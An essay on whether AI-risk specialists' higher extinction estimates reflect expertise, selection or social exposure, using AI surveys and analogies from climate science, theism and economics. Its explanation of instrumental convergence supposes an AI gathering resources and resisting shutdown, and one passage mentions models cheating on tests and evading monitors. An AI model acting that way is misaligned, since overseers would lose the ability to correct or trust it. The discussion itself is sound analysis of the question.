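# Expertise or selection: how to tell why people who work on AI risk give higher risk estimates

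## The correlation between work on AI risk and higher risk estimates

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to rate those dangers higher than other AI researchers do, and much higher than skilled forecasters from outside the field do. Surveys usually ask for a risk estimate, which is the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Authors at the main AI conferences and journals gave a median of 10% at the end of 2024. Leading figures in the field that tries to prevent such a disaster gave a median of 25% to a closely related question early in 2026.

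The link between work on AI risk and higher risk estimates is a belief–experience correlation, meaning a correlation between experience of a subject and a particular view of it. The work may teach people something that others have missed, worried people may be more likely to take up the work and stay in it, or newcomers may adopt their colleagues' opinions. Someone who has no time to study AI risk needs to know which of these causes contributes most in order to decide whether to believe the specialists.

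### How the numbers came about

Most evidence on the views of AI researchers at large comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. The organisers invite people who have published at leading AI venues, whatever their interest in risk. AI Impacts published the results of the latest wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the fieldwork dates from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

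The general question, which has no end date, is how likely the respondent thinks it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Portfolio reports a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10% in the 2024 wave, and the Czech site SMARTmania gives the same figures, rounded. The mean is well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The organisers pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

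In 2023 the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Only 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered it because each received a random subset of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. Wording also affects the estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes four versions of the question about extinction-like outcomes, of which each respondent answers two. The median that year was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the fourth. The 2016 wave used only one of these approaches, asking respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

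With a one-in-ten reply rate, the respondents may not be representative of the researchers invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, and in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* she guessed that the respondents would lean towards junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 wave, and in the peer-reviewed version Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups had replied at similar rates. This suggests that the mix of groups in the sample was not badly skewed, but it cannot show whether the more worried members of each group were the ones who answered. The organisers of the 2024 wave think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less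 at the venues from which the sample came.

The other main survey is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the procedure was much slower than a questionnaire. Participants made forecasts, worked on them in teams over four stages, and wrote out their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for these explanations.

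Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. It is unknown whether this also rewards accuracy over decades.

The XPT question was narrower than the ESPAI's. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by a given year. For 2100, the median was 3% among the 29 AI experts and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters, a ratio of about 8. For 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 200.

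In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in the field, polled attendees, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean estimate was 34%.

| Who answered, and when | Event in question | Time limit | Median |
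|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, XPT, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at AI venues, ESPAI, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Authors at AI venues, ESPAI, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none | 10% |
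| 59 Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The medians rise steadily down the table partly because the questions were worded differently. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is four times their figure for extinction, a larger gap than the factor of two and a half between the 2024 ESPAI respondents and the Summit attendees. The table therefore doesn't show that ordinary AI researchers worry more than the XPT's AI experts did, because the researchers answered a looser question, two years later, without a tournament's incentives.

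Time limits matter as well. In September 2026, according to Insider.gr's version of a Bloomberg article, the head of one of the safety research teams at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" above 10%. That is a much stronger claim than 10% with no end date. Compared with the ESPAI, the Summit's cut-off at 2100 should lower its figures, but its inclusion of every cause, such as nuclear war, should raise them. Other causes would have to account for about 15 of the 25 points to close the gap, which seems a lot for a group so occupied with AI, but the two groups answered different questions.

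The comparison within the XPT avoids these problems because both groups answered identical questions in the same months under the same rules. It is the cleanest evidence in the table that the correlation is real. However, it includes only 29 AI experts, predates the release of ChatGPT, and compares AI specialists with generalists rather than risk specialists with other AI researchers.

All these numbers are probably out of date. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) described a community that had quickly gone from worry to open alarm about the next few years, and reported that some sceptical observers had partly come round.

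### Two kinds of depth

"Expert" is an awkward word for this subject, because a person can know a great deal about AI but little about the arguments that it might be catastrophic. ML depth is technical experience in machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. It includes designing models, training them, and publishing results. Safety depth is knowledge of the literature on AI risk and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. A person can have either without the other. For example, a policy analyst may have read extensively about alignment but never trained a model.

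The ESPAI selects for ML expertise, since it invites only people who have published at a technical venue. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers, who rated their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (never heard of it) to 4 (worked on it) and on average reported moderate familiarity. The survey defined safety broadly, as making systems robust, trustworthy and faithful to their operators' intentions, so researchers who reported moderate familiarity may have read little about extinction. The Summit's attendees are selected for their work on existential risk, and many may not be engineers. Superforecasters are selected for their forecasting record and need no expertise in ML or safety.

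People who give high risk estimates may also worry more about other problems. Someone could think a disaster 10% likely and still be more concerned about fake videos, for example. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

### Expertise, selection and exposure

According to the expertise explanation, experience gives people evidence or skill that moves their estimates towards the truth. A roofer who has inspected a roof may have good reason to worry about it more than the family living under it. Expertise can also make people worry less, as it presumably does for pilots, who have good reason to fear turbulence less than their passengers do. If the expertise explanation is right about AI risk, the specialists' higher estimates are closer to the truth than everyone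 else's.

Under the selection explanation, people who already hold a view are more likely to enter a field, to stay in it or to answer a survey about it. Dog groomers, for example, are fonder of dogs than the average person, and most of them were before they took the job. Selection can be very strong even without specialist training. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University whose organisers asked the audience a version of the ESPAI's general question before it began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers attribute the difference partly to the audience having chosen to come, and partly to changed wording, a different answer format and the two years between the surveys.

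Selection also occurs through invitations. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Several spoke of extinction, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put its probability at about 50%. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

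Selection also affects the low estimates, because people who expect great things of AI are more likely to make a career of building it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as one weakness of expert surveys that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The ESPAI median is therefore not a neutral baseline for comparison with the specialists' estimates.

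The exposure explanation, like the expertise explanation, holds that people's estimates change after they enter the field, but it says they move towards those of the community, whatever the evidence. Conditions in AI safety favour this, as its non-profits form what Mother Jones calls "a small world". But while exposure could push specialists' estimates up, it could also hold superforecasters' estimates down. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute point out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

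### Why one survey cannot tell them apart

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people know something about AI and 100 of them work on AI risk. In a survey, 80 of the 100 specialists give a risk estimate of 30% and the other 20 give 5%, for an average of 25%. Among the 900 others, 90 give 30% and 810 give 5%, for an average of 7.5%.

These answers could arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that before anyone specialised, 170 of the 1,000 people already gave 30% and the other 830 gave 5%, and that 80 of the first group and 20 of the second went into the field. The survey answers would be the same if the 100 who went in had been a representative sample, with 10 giving 30% and 90 giving 5%, and 70 of those 90 had later raised their estimate to 30%. Even if we knew that the 70 had changed their minds, the survey would not show whether an argument had convinced them or they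 had wanted to agree with their colleagues.

In general, let *D* be the difference between the average estimates of specialists and of others. If the others have not changed their minds in the meantime, then

*D* = *S* + *K* + *X*

where *S* is the difference that already existed between the two groups before anyone joined, *K* is the average change that evidence and skill produced in the specialists, and *X* is the average change that their company produced. A survey at a single date measures *D*, here 17.5 percentage points. It gives one equation for three unknowns, and *S* = 17.5 fits as well as *K* = 17.5 or any mixture. A larger sample only measures *D* more precisely. Breaking the answers down further, for instance by how much thought respondents have given to the subject, which the ESPAI records, yields a finer pattern of differences, each with the same three possible sources.

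With the invented numbers, the same survey can justify an outsider's estimate close to 25% or below 10%, depending on why the specialists' estimates are higher. If the 70 who changed their minds did so because of evidence, the specialists know something relevant, and the outsider should move a long way from 7.5% towards 25%. If they were influenced by the people around them, the specialists' estimates before they joined averaged 7.5%, the same as everyone else's, and the later rise is not evidence about AI. If the specialists were worried from the start, their views should count only as those of 100 people among 1,000, and the average of all 1,000 is 9.25%.

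These calculations treat the opinions people held before they joined as equally good, but they may not have been. Some people who were already worried when they joined may have changed careers because they read the arguments carefully and found them sound. In that case, selection has brought the best-informed people into the field, and their estimates deserve extra weight even if the work itself taught them nothing. Selection is a reason to discount specialists' estimates only to the extent that temperament, fashion or friends led them to their views.

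## The case that the higher estimates reflect knowledge

People who favor the expertise explanation think most machine-learning researchers have missed important arguments about AI risk. One of these is instrumental convergence, the claim that capable systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. Nearly any task is easier with more money, computing power and information, and a system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. A system that plans well enough to notice this has a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, even if its designers gave it a harmless job. If it is also more capable than its supervisors, they may fail to notice or correct its behavior. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a system scalable oversight.

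The instrumental convergence argument bears on a common reason for low risk estimates, that people could always turn a dangerous system off. Many AI researchers seem never to have considered the argument. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, argues that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of AI, such as computer vision, and that this no more makes them safety experts than writing software makes someone a cybersecurity expert.

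If he is right, a low estimate from someone who has not studied the question is a first impression, and a survey that averages it with the specialists' estimates gives it too much weight. Similarly, a patient choosing a cancer treatment cares much more about what oncologists think of it than what cardiologists think, although both are doctors.

### What shared evidence should do to estimates

If specialists are worried because of what they have learned, their estimates should follow certain patterns. An invented example shows why. An economist and a programmer start to read about AI risk, the economist with a risk estimate of 1% and the programmer with one of 10%. Suppose that each finding they read about is twice as likely to turn up if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if AI is not. By Bayes' rule, each finding then doubles the odds, meaning the probability that the catastrophe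 happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. After *n* findings,

odds = starting odds × 2ⁿ

| Findings read | Economist's estimate | Programmer's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 7% | 47% | 40 |
| 6 | 39% | 88% | 48 |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 8 |

If knowledge explains the specialists' worry, and each finding raises their estimates of the risk, a survey should find that estimates rise steadily with the amount of relevant work people have done. If the findings were reassuring, estimates would fall steadily instead.

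The two readers also start far apart and end up close together. Their agreement means more if they trained separately, because a shared teacher could have given them the same opinion without any evidence. But in the table, the gap widens before it narrows. Only strong evidence brings the readers together, and evidence that leaves most specialists between 5% and 50% may leave them further apart, in percentage points, than they were as beginners. Agreement between independently trained experts would therefore support the expertise explanation, but disagreement would count against it only if the evidence were supposed to be overwhelming.

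A similar argument applies to subfields of AI safety, such as research on the inner workings of AI models and research on government policy. If the evidence concerns advanced AI in general, and people in both subfields know most of it, their estimates should be similar. Their estimates could still differ because each group knows its own part of the evidence best, but the differences should be smaller among people who read widely.

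The calculation assumes that each finding is new. Someone who reads the same argument in ten essays has learned it once, but if they doubled the odds each time, their estimate would rise as steadily as that of someone who had found ten separate pieces of evidence. A dose-response is therefore expected if readers are gaining knowledge, but it doesn't prove that they are.

### The precedent of climate science

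Climate science is the best-documented case of a similar pattern in a field whose central finding is well established. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,372 researchers who had taken a public position on whether human emissions caused most of the warming of the previous half-century. It classes researchers as convinced if they had signed statements saying so or had contributed to the scientific volume of the 2007 report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and as unconvinced if they had signed statements of scepticism. Only three people fell into both groups.

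About 66% of the whole list was convinced, compared with 97% to 98% of the 200 researchers with the most climate publications. The informative result is this increase with publications. The 66% does not estimate opinion among scientists, because it depends on which petitions the team found and who chose to sign them.

Later work found the same tendency in ordinary surveys. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) brought together the studies that had measured agreement on human-caused warming, and several of them let us compare a broad sample of scientists with the specialists within it.

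| Group and year | Agreement in the whole sample | Agreement among the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Members of two US societies for meteorology and geophysics, 1991 | 66% of 400 | 67% of 97 doing research on global warming |
| Earth scientists, 2009 | 82% of 3,146 | 97% of 77 climatologists who actively published on climate |
| Climate authors and signatories of public statements, 2012 | 84% of 1,461 | 89% of 623 with more than ten climate publications |
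| Members of the American Meteorological Society, 2013 | 73% of 1,821 | 93% of 124 climate experts who mostly published on climate |
| Scientists at a group of US universities, 2014 | 92% of 698 | 97% of 306 who mainly studied climate change |
| Members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 2015 | 87% of 3,748 | 93% of 132 working Earth scientists with doctorates |

Each survey worded its question differently, so the rows are not comparable with one another. Within each row, agreement was 1 to 20 percentage points higher among specialists than in the whole sample. In the 2009 survey, according to Skeptical Science's *It's settled*, agreement was 47% among economic geologists and 64% among meteorologists, compared with 82% among all Earth scientists.

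Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The 97% in the 2009 survey is based on 77 people. The 93% in the 2013 survey includes specialists whom the organisers asked a further question after they first answered that too little was known. Without them the figure is 88%. Economic geologists often work for companies that extract oil, gas and minerals, so their low figure may reflect who employs them as well as what they know. The almost flat result for 1991 suggests that the gradient doesn't always appear. It may have appeared only as the evidence accumulated, but a single early survey with 97 specialists can't establish that.

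Cook and colleagues wrote their paper in response to Richard Tol, an economist who had divided the same surveys into subgroups and reported agreement ranging from 7% to 100%. They objected that he had counted people without expertise in climate science. They also pointed out that his 7% came from a group that researchers had selected because its members were unconvinced, so the selection determined the result.

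### Gatekeeping and the evidence outsiders can check

Climate sceptics have another explanation for the gradient. If editors and reviewers reject papers that question human-caused warming, sceptics will publish less, and any study that measures expertise by publications will class them as less expert. The objection is most serious for the study by Anderegg and colleagues, which ranked researchers this way.

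Sceptics found support for the charge in e-mails stolen from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and released in 2009. Climate Audit's *Climategatekeeping* (2009) reprints one in which Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Defenders answered that the IPCC had discussed five papers by Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, two prominent critics. Climate Audit replied that the e-mails also showed gatekeeping unrelated to those two. John Christy, a climate scientist personally attacked in the e-mails, complained in a report by the broadcaster KPBS (2009) that the field's politics made it harder for him to publish and to get research money.

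In 2014 *The Times* of London reported that *Environmental Research Letters* had rejected a paper by Lennart Bengtsson after a reviewer called it harmful because sceptics might exploit it. The journal said that the newspaper had quoted the reviewer out of context and that the editors had more fundamental objections. According to Carbon Brief's *Top scientific journal rejects Times front page article claims*, the journal took the unusual step of releasing the full review. It later published *Consensus on consensus*, so sceptics could say that one set of editors was judging both sides.

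The e-mail is good evidence that at least one influential scientist wanted to exclude papers, but it does not show that exclusion was common enough to produce the gradient. In a reply to critics on the website RealClimate, Anderegg and colleagues said that nobody had offered data for systematic suppression, and that their counts came from Google Scholar, which indexes journals open to sceptical papers. They also compared qualifications, which journal editors don't control. In a sample of the unconvinced researchers, 30% had no documented doctorate in the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of publishing climate scientists. Nearly half of the rest of the sample did research in geology. This comparison makes it unlikely that gatekeeping explains the whole gradient, though gatekeeping may have contributed.

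The better reply relies on evidence that does not depend on the experts' careers. As Anderegg and colleagues note, much of the most convincing evidence for human-caused warming is the physics of the greenhouse effect, which scientists understood long before they began the statistical studies that attribute warming to its causes. John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation in 1859, and Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Any well-equipped laboratory can repeat Tyndall's measurement, and biased editors could not change the result, even if they had raised the consensus from, say, 85% to 97%.

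Outsiders can check less of the case for AI risk. Anyone can look for errors in the argument about instrumental convergence, and outsiders with access to current AI systems can test whether these resist correction. But nobody can measure whether much more capable systems would resist it, or whether people would permanently lose control. This matters because a gradient also occurs in fields with no sound evidence. Homeopaths know the homeopathic literature better than other doctors do, and they believe in it more. The climate gradient is persuasive largely because outsiders can check the main claim without relying on climate scientists.

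The climate surveys also asked whether people accepted a finding about the past, whereas AI surveys ask for the probability of a future event. Even at the Summit on Existential Security, the median answer was 25%, which implies that a catastrophe before 2100 is less likely than not. The climate precedent therefore more strongly supports taking the specialists' worry seriously than adopting their estimates.

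### Which expertise counts

Some people accept that expertise explains differences in risk estimates but think that the relevant expertise is deep experience with machine learning, and that it lowers the estimate. Someone who has trained many models knows how they fail and how much their behaviour depends on their training data. They may find it implausible that a future system would develop its own plans and carry them out against resistance. Someone who has read the alignment literature but lacks this experience may mistake a thought experiment for a description of real systems.

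Climate scientists hardly dispute whether specialists' views reflect expertise or selection, because climatologists are Earth scientists with additional specialist knowledge. But the dispute does arise in AI, where Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts.

Yann LeCun is the most prominent sceptic of this kind. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that underlie current AI, and according to Field he considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero. But the other two winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. All three understand machine learning about as well as anyone alive, so expertise in it can't settle the estimate alone in either direction. It could still lower estimates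 on average, but three people are too few to show whether it does.

A participant in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, made a similar complaint in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The participant wrote that most of the "AI-concerned camp" had only "a surface level understanding of ML" and had not engaged with substantial critics such as Pope. This is presumably Quintin Pope, a researcher who argues that AI systems are easier to control than the alignment literature suggests. If the complaint is accurate, the tournament's AI experts may have given higher estimates because they were unfamiliar with the technology.

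That is one anonymous person's impression. The same person also wrote that the tournament's design did not allow people to get deep into particular disagreements. In the same discussion, another participant, who believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, said the conversation was barely better than ordinary internet talk and that only about a third of the group had joined in. If so, the superforecasters' low estimates did not come from careful examination of the arguments either.

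One biology expert in the tournament gave higher estimates for biological catastrophes than the superforecasters did, because of advances in synthetic biology. The expert could not persuade them, partly because the tournament restricted the sharing of dangerous information. In a case like this, specialists' estimates could be higher because they have knowledge that the generalists never saw. On the AI questions, however, the same expert copied what everyone else was predicting, so the experts' forecasts in the tournament were not always independent opinions.

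The risk of a permanent AI catastrophe depends on several questions, and a leading expert on one may be an amateur on the others. For AI to cause such a catastrophe, people must build systems far more capable than today's, the systems must act against their developers' intentions, people must fail to stop them, and the damage must be irreversible. ML expertise helps most with whether such systems are likely and how training shapes them. Safety expertise helps most with how their aims could go wrong and how supervision could fail. Whether the damage would be irreversible depends on subjects such as biology, military affairs and supply chains, which neither group necessarily knows well. For example, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten with a degree in ecology and evolutionary biology thought that a population as large as ours would take a long time to go extinct, even after a disaster that killed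 nearly everyone.

### Expert judgement without feedback

A more general objection applies to everyone who gives a number. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition goes wrong, and Klein for studies of firefighters whose quick decisions were usually right, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

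Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they could not at first explain how. Later interviews identified the signs they had been using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts fail it too. Kahneman and Klein cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They concluded that the specialists did poorly because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

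An AI catastrophe seems to fail both conditions. It has never happened, so nobody has learned which signs precede it, and if it did happen there might be no one left to learn from it. Years spent thinking about it don't give a researcher the kind of practice that years on a hospital ward provide. Kahneman and Klein also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so the certainty behind Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero doesn't make either estimate more credible. Superforecasters have practised on questions whose answers became known, but mostly over periods much shorter than the decades at issue here, and whether their skill carries over is a separate question.

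The best reply is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which they describe as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. The specialists offer an explicit argument that other people can examine step by step, and don't claim to recognise an approaching AI catastrophe as a nurse recognises an infection. Engineers who have tested the steel and know the loads can give good reasons to expect a new kind of bridge to collapse, even if they have never seen one like it fall.

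How far the reply succeeds depends on how many steps of the AI argument have had a comparable test. Kahneman and Klein observed that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they called fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Safety researchers can find out quickly whether a model cheats on a test or whether a monitoring method catches it, and machine-learning researchers can find out quickly whether a training method works, so their judgement on these matters deserves trust. Turning such results into a probability of catastrophe is a different task. It closely resembles the long-range forecasting at which Tetlock's experts failed, although they too could give explicit reasons for their views. A safety researcher may understand better than almost anyone how an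 AI system could escape control and still have no practised skill at telling a 5% chance of catastrophe from a 25% chance. A machine-learning researcher who puts the chance at zero may lack that skill too.

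## The case that they reflect who joins, who stays and whom they meet

People are more likely to spend a career trying to prevent AI from ending civilisation if they think the chance of it is one in five than if they think it is one in a million. So even if nobody learned anything from working on AI risk, we should expect the people who do it to give higher risk estimates than everyone else. This could happen without any of them being foolish or dishonest.

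### Entering, staying and answering

Selection can happen when people enter the field, when they decide whether to stay, and when a survey arrives in their inbox.

People mostly select themselves into work on AI risk, because it seems most valuable to those who think the danger is large. Employers and funders add to the effect. An organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe will probably prefer an applicant who believes in the danger to an equally able one who doesn't, much as a political party prefers to hire its supporters.

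A researcher may conclude after three years of reading that the danger is small. She has then lost her main reason for doing the work, and if she takes another job, surveys of the field will no longer include her, but they will still include colleagues who became more worried. Departures like hers can raise the field's average estimate even if the people who joined have not become more worried on average. Departures can also lower the average, for example if the most frightened people burn out or leave to campaign.

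Finally, people who care about a subject are more likely to answer surveys about it. Unlike the other two kinds of selection, this one changes a survey's results without changing views within the field.

### Deference, shared reading and daily contact

The exposure explanation is about what happens to people after they join the field. Newcomers who have no estimate of their own may defer to a senior colleague who knows more. This is often sensible, but it makes the group's agreement less informative. If 40 people at a workshop have taken their estimates from the same three researchers, a poll of all 43 contains at most three independent estimates.

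Shared reading can have a similar effect even when no one defers to anyone. If newcomers learn the subject from the same introductory essays and courses, they see the same arguments and examples in the same order. They may never encounter objections that someone with a different education would think of immediately.

Repeated contact works more slowly. An idea that sounds bizarre at first can seem ordinary after many conversations with people who take it for granted. Giving an estimate of 1% is also awkward when everybody else says 30%, especially if they are one's friends, employer and likely future employers. This pressure can bias even honest people's estimates if they check the arguments for 1% a little more carefully than the arguments for 30%.

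All three mechanisms could equally operate among sceptics. A doctoral student in a laboratory where people laugh at talk of extinction will probably find it easy to give a low estimate, and may never read the literature that would challenge it.

### Selection among arguments

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, applied the idea of selection to arguments as well as people in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He thought the risk was important, but objected to people who considered catastrophe nearly certain or gave estimates such as 80% by 2070. One of his reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent years looking for convincing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no comparable community had put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't. A newcomer who reads everything available will therefore find a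 collection skewed towards danger, whatever the truth is. He also distrusted the community's social dynamics, and long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts.

His point about arguments is a problem for the economist whose risk estimate rose from 1% to 39% because each of six findings doubled her odds. She is right to double her odds each time if the findings are a fair sample of the evidence. Suppose instead that they come from a community that searches hard for reasons to worry and passes on the best ones. It might have an 80% chance of producing six persuasive arguments if AI is dangerous and a 40% chance if it isn't. Hearing all six should then double her odds only once, raising her estimate from 1% to 2%.

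The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. The economist learns almost nothing from hearing six persuasive arguments if clever people would find that many for almost any frightening conclusion, but she learns a lot if good arguments for false conclusions are rare. She can avoid part of the problem by examining the arguments herself, since a valid argument from true premises is sound whoever went looking for it. But most arguments about AI risk depend on judgments of plausibility, which people make poorly when they have heard only one side.

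The imbalance may also be smaller than Sempere suggested. Researchers such as Yann LeCun have argued publicly for low estimates, and AI companies have a commercial interest in good arguments that their products are safe. But a sceptic who thinks the worry is silly may write one essay about it and go back to other work, while people who are worried write about it for years.

### Why most philosophers of religion believe in God

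The clearest case of a gap that selection probably explains comes from philosophy. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers Survey, which invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments to give their views on the discipline's main questions. Of the 931 who replied, about 15% accepted or leaned towards theism. The share was 72% among the 47 who specialised in philosophy of religion and about 12% among the rest.

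This gap is larger than any in the climate surveys, where agreement among specialists was at most 20 percentage points higher than in the whole sample. Philosophers of religion also know the arguments for and against God better than other philosophers do. If we trusted specialists whenever they disagreed with their colleagues, this gap would be impressive evidence that God exists, but few atheists have treated it that way.

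In *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion about their backgrounds and motives. Many had come to the subject because of their faith or upbringing. Some described their work as faith seeking understanding, an old phrase for using reason to understand what one already believes. Among those who had since changed their minds, more had moved away from theism than towards it. If these accounts reflect the field as a whole, it is mostly theist because of what people believed when they entered it, not because of the work itself. De Cruz concluded that personal history definitely influences these philosophers' views, and more tentatively that this should worry us. Her respondents were volunteers describing their own past, so selection and faulty memory could affect her results too.

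Attrition probably contributes as well. Keith Parsons, an atheist who had written about the arguments for God for many years, announced in 2010 that he was giving up philosophy of religion because he could no longer take the case for theism seriously. Departures like his make the field a little more theist even if nobody in it changes their mind.

The comparison with AI risk is imperfect. Most people acquire a view about God in childhood, long before they could evaluate a philosophical argument, but hardly anyone grows up with a view about AI alignment. Someone who was already worried about AI when they joined the field may have got the worry from an argument they read as an adult, or from a film or a friend. De Cruz's work suggests that asking people how they came to a subject would be informative, though their answers would depend on memory.

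### Why economics students give less

Research on economics students shows how to separate selection into a field from what happens afterwards. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, asked whether learning a theory in which people act out of self-interest makes students more selfish. One test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. About 60% of economics majors defected, compared with about 39% of other students.

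Other findings pointed the same way. Etzioni (2015) describes an experiment by Carter and Irons with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Economics students were much more likely to offer small sums. *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person?* (Conversable Economist, 2014) reports that academic economists were also more likely than other academics to give nothing to charity.

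These comparisons cannot separate selection from exposure because each one, like the surveys of AI researchers, compares two groups at a single point in time. Frank and colleagues acknowledged that economists might have been more self-interested to begin with, and might have chosen the subject partly for that reason.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) argued in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that the way students play games is a poor guide to how they behave outside the laboratory. They left addressed envelopes containing cash in classrooms. About 56% were posted back from economics classes and 31% from other classes, though the experiment used only a few dozen envelopes. In reply, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) conceded in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* that the field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. But they argued that the courses could still have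 an effect, because economics training encourages the view that self-interest is people's main motive, those who hold this view expect others to defect, and people who expect others to defect nearly always defect themselves.

In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) could compare the same students before and after they studied economics. When students at the University of Washington registered for classes each quarter, the form asked whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now (ATN), which lobbied for lower fees. The university's records also contained each student's major and the dates of any economics courses. The data covered 8,743 students, according to Standup Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*.

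In a given quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors, according to figures from a newspaper article by Bauman quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function*. For ATN, it was 10% against almost 15%. Taking economics courses did not reduce the economics majors' giving further, so Bauman and Rose attributed their lower giving to selection. Students who took economics courses but majored in something else did give less afterwards, which they called an indoctrination effect.

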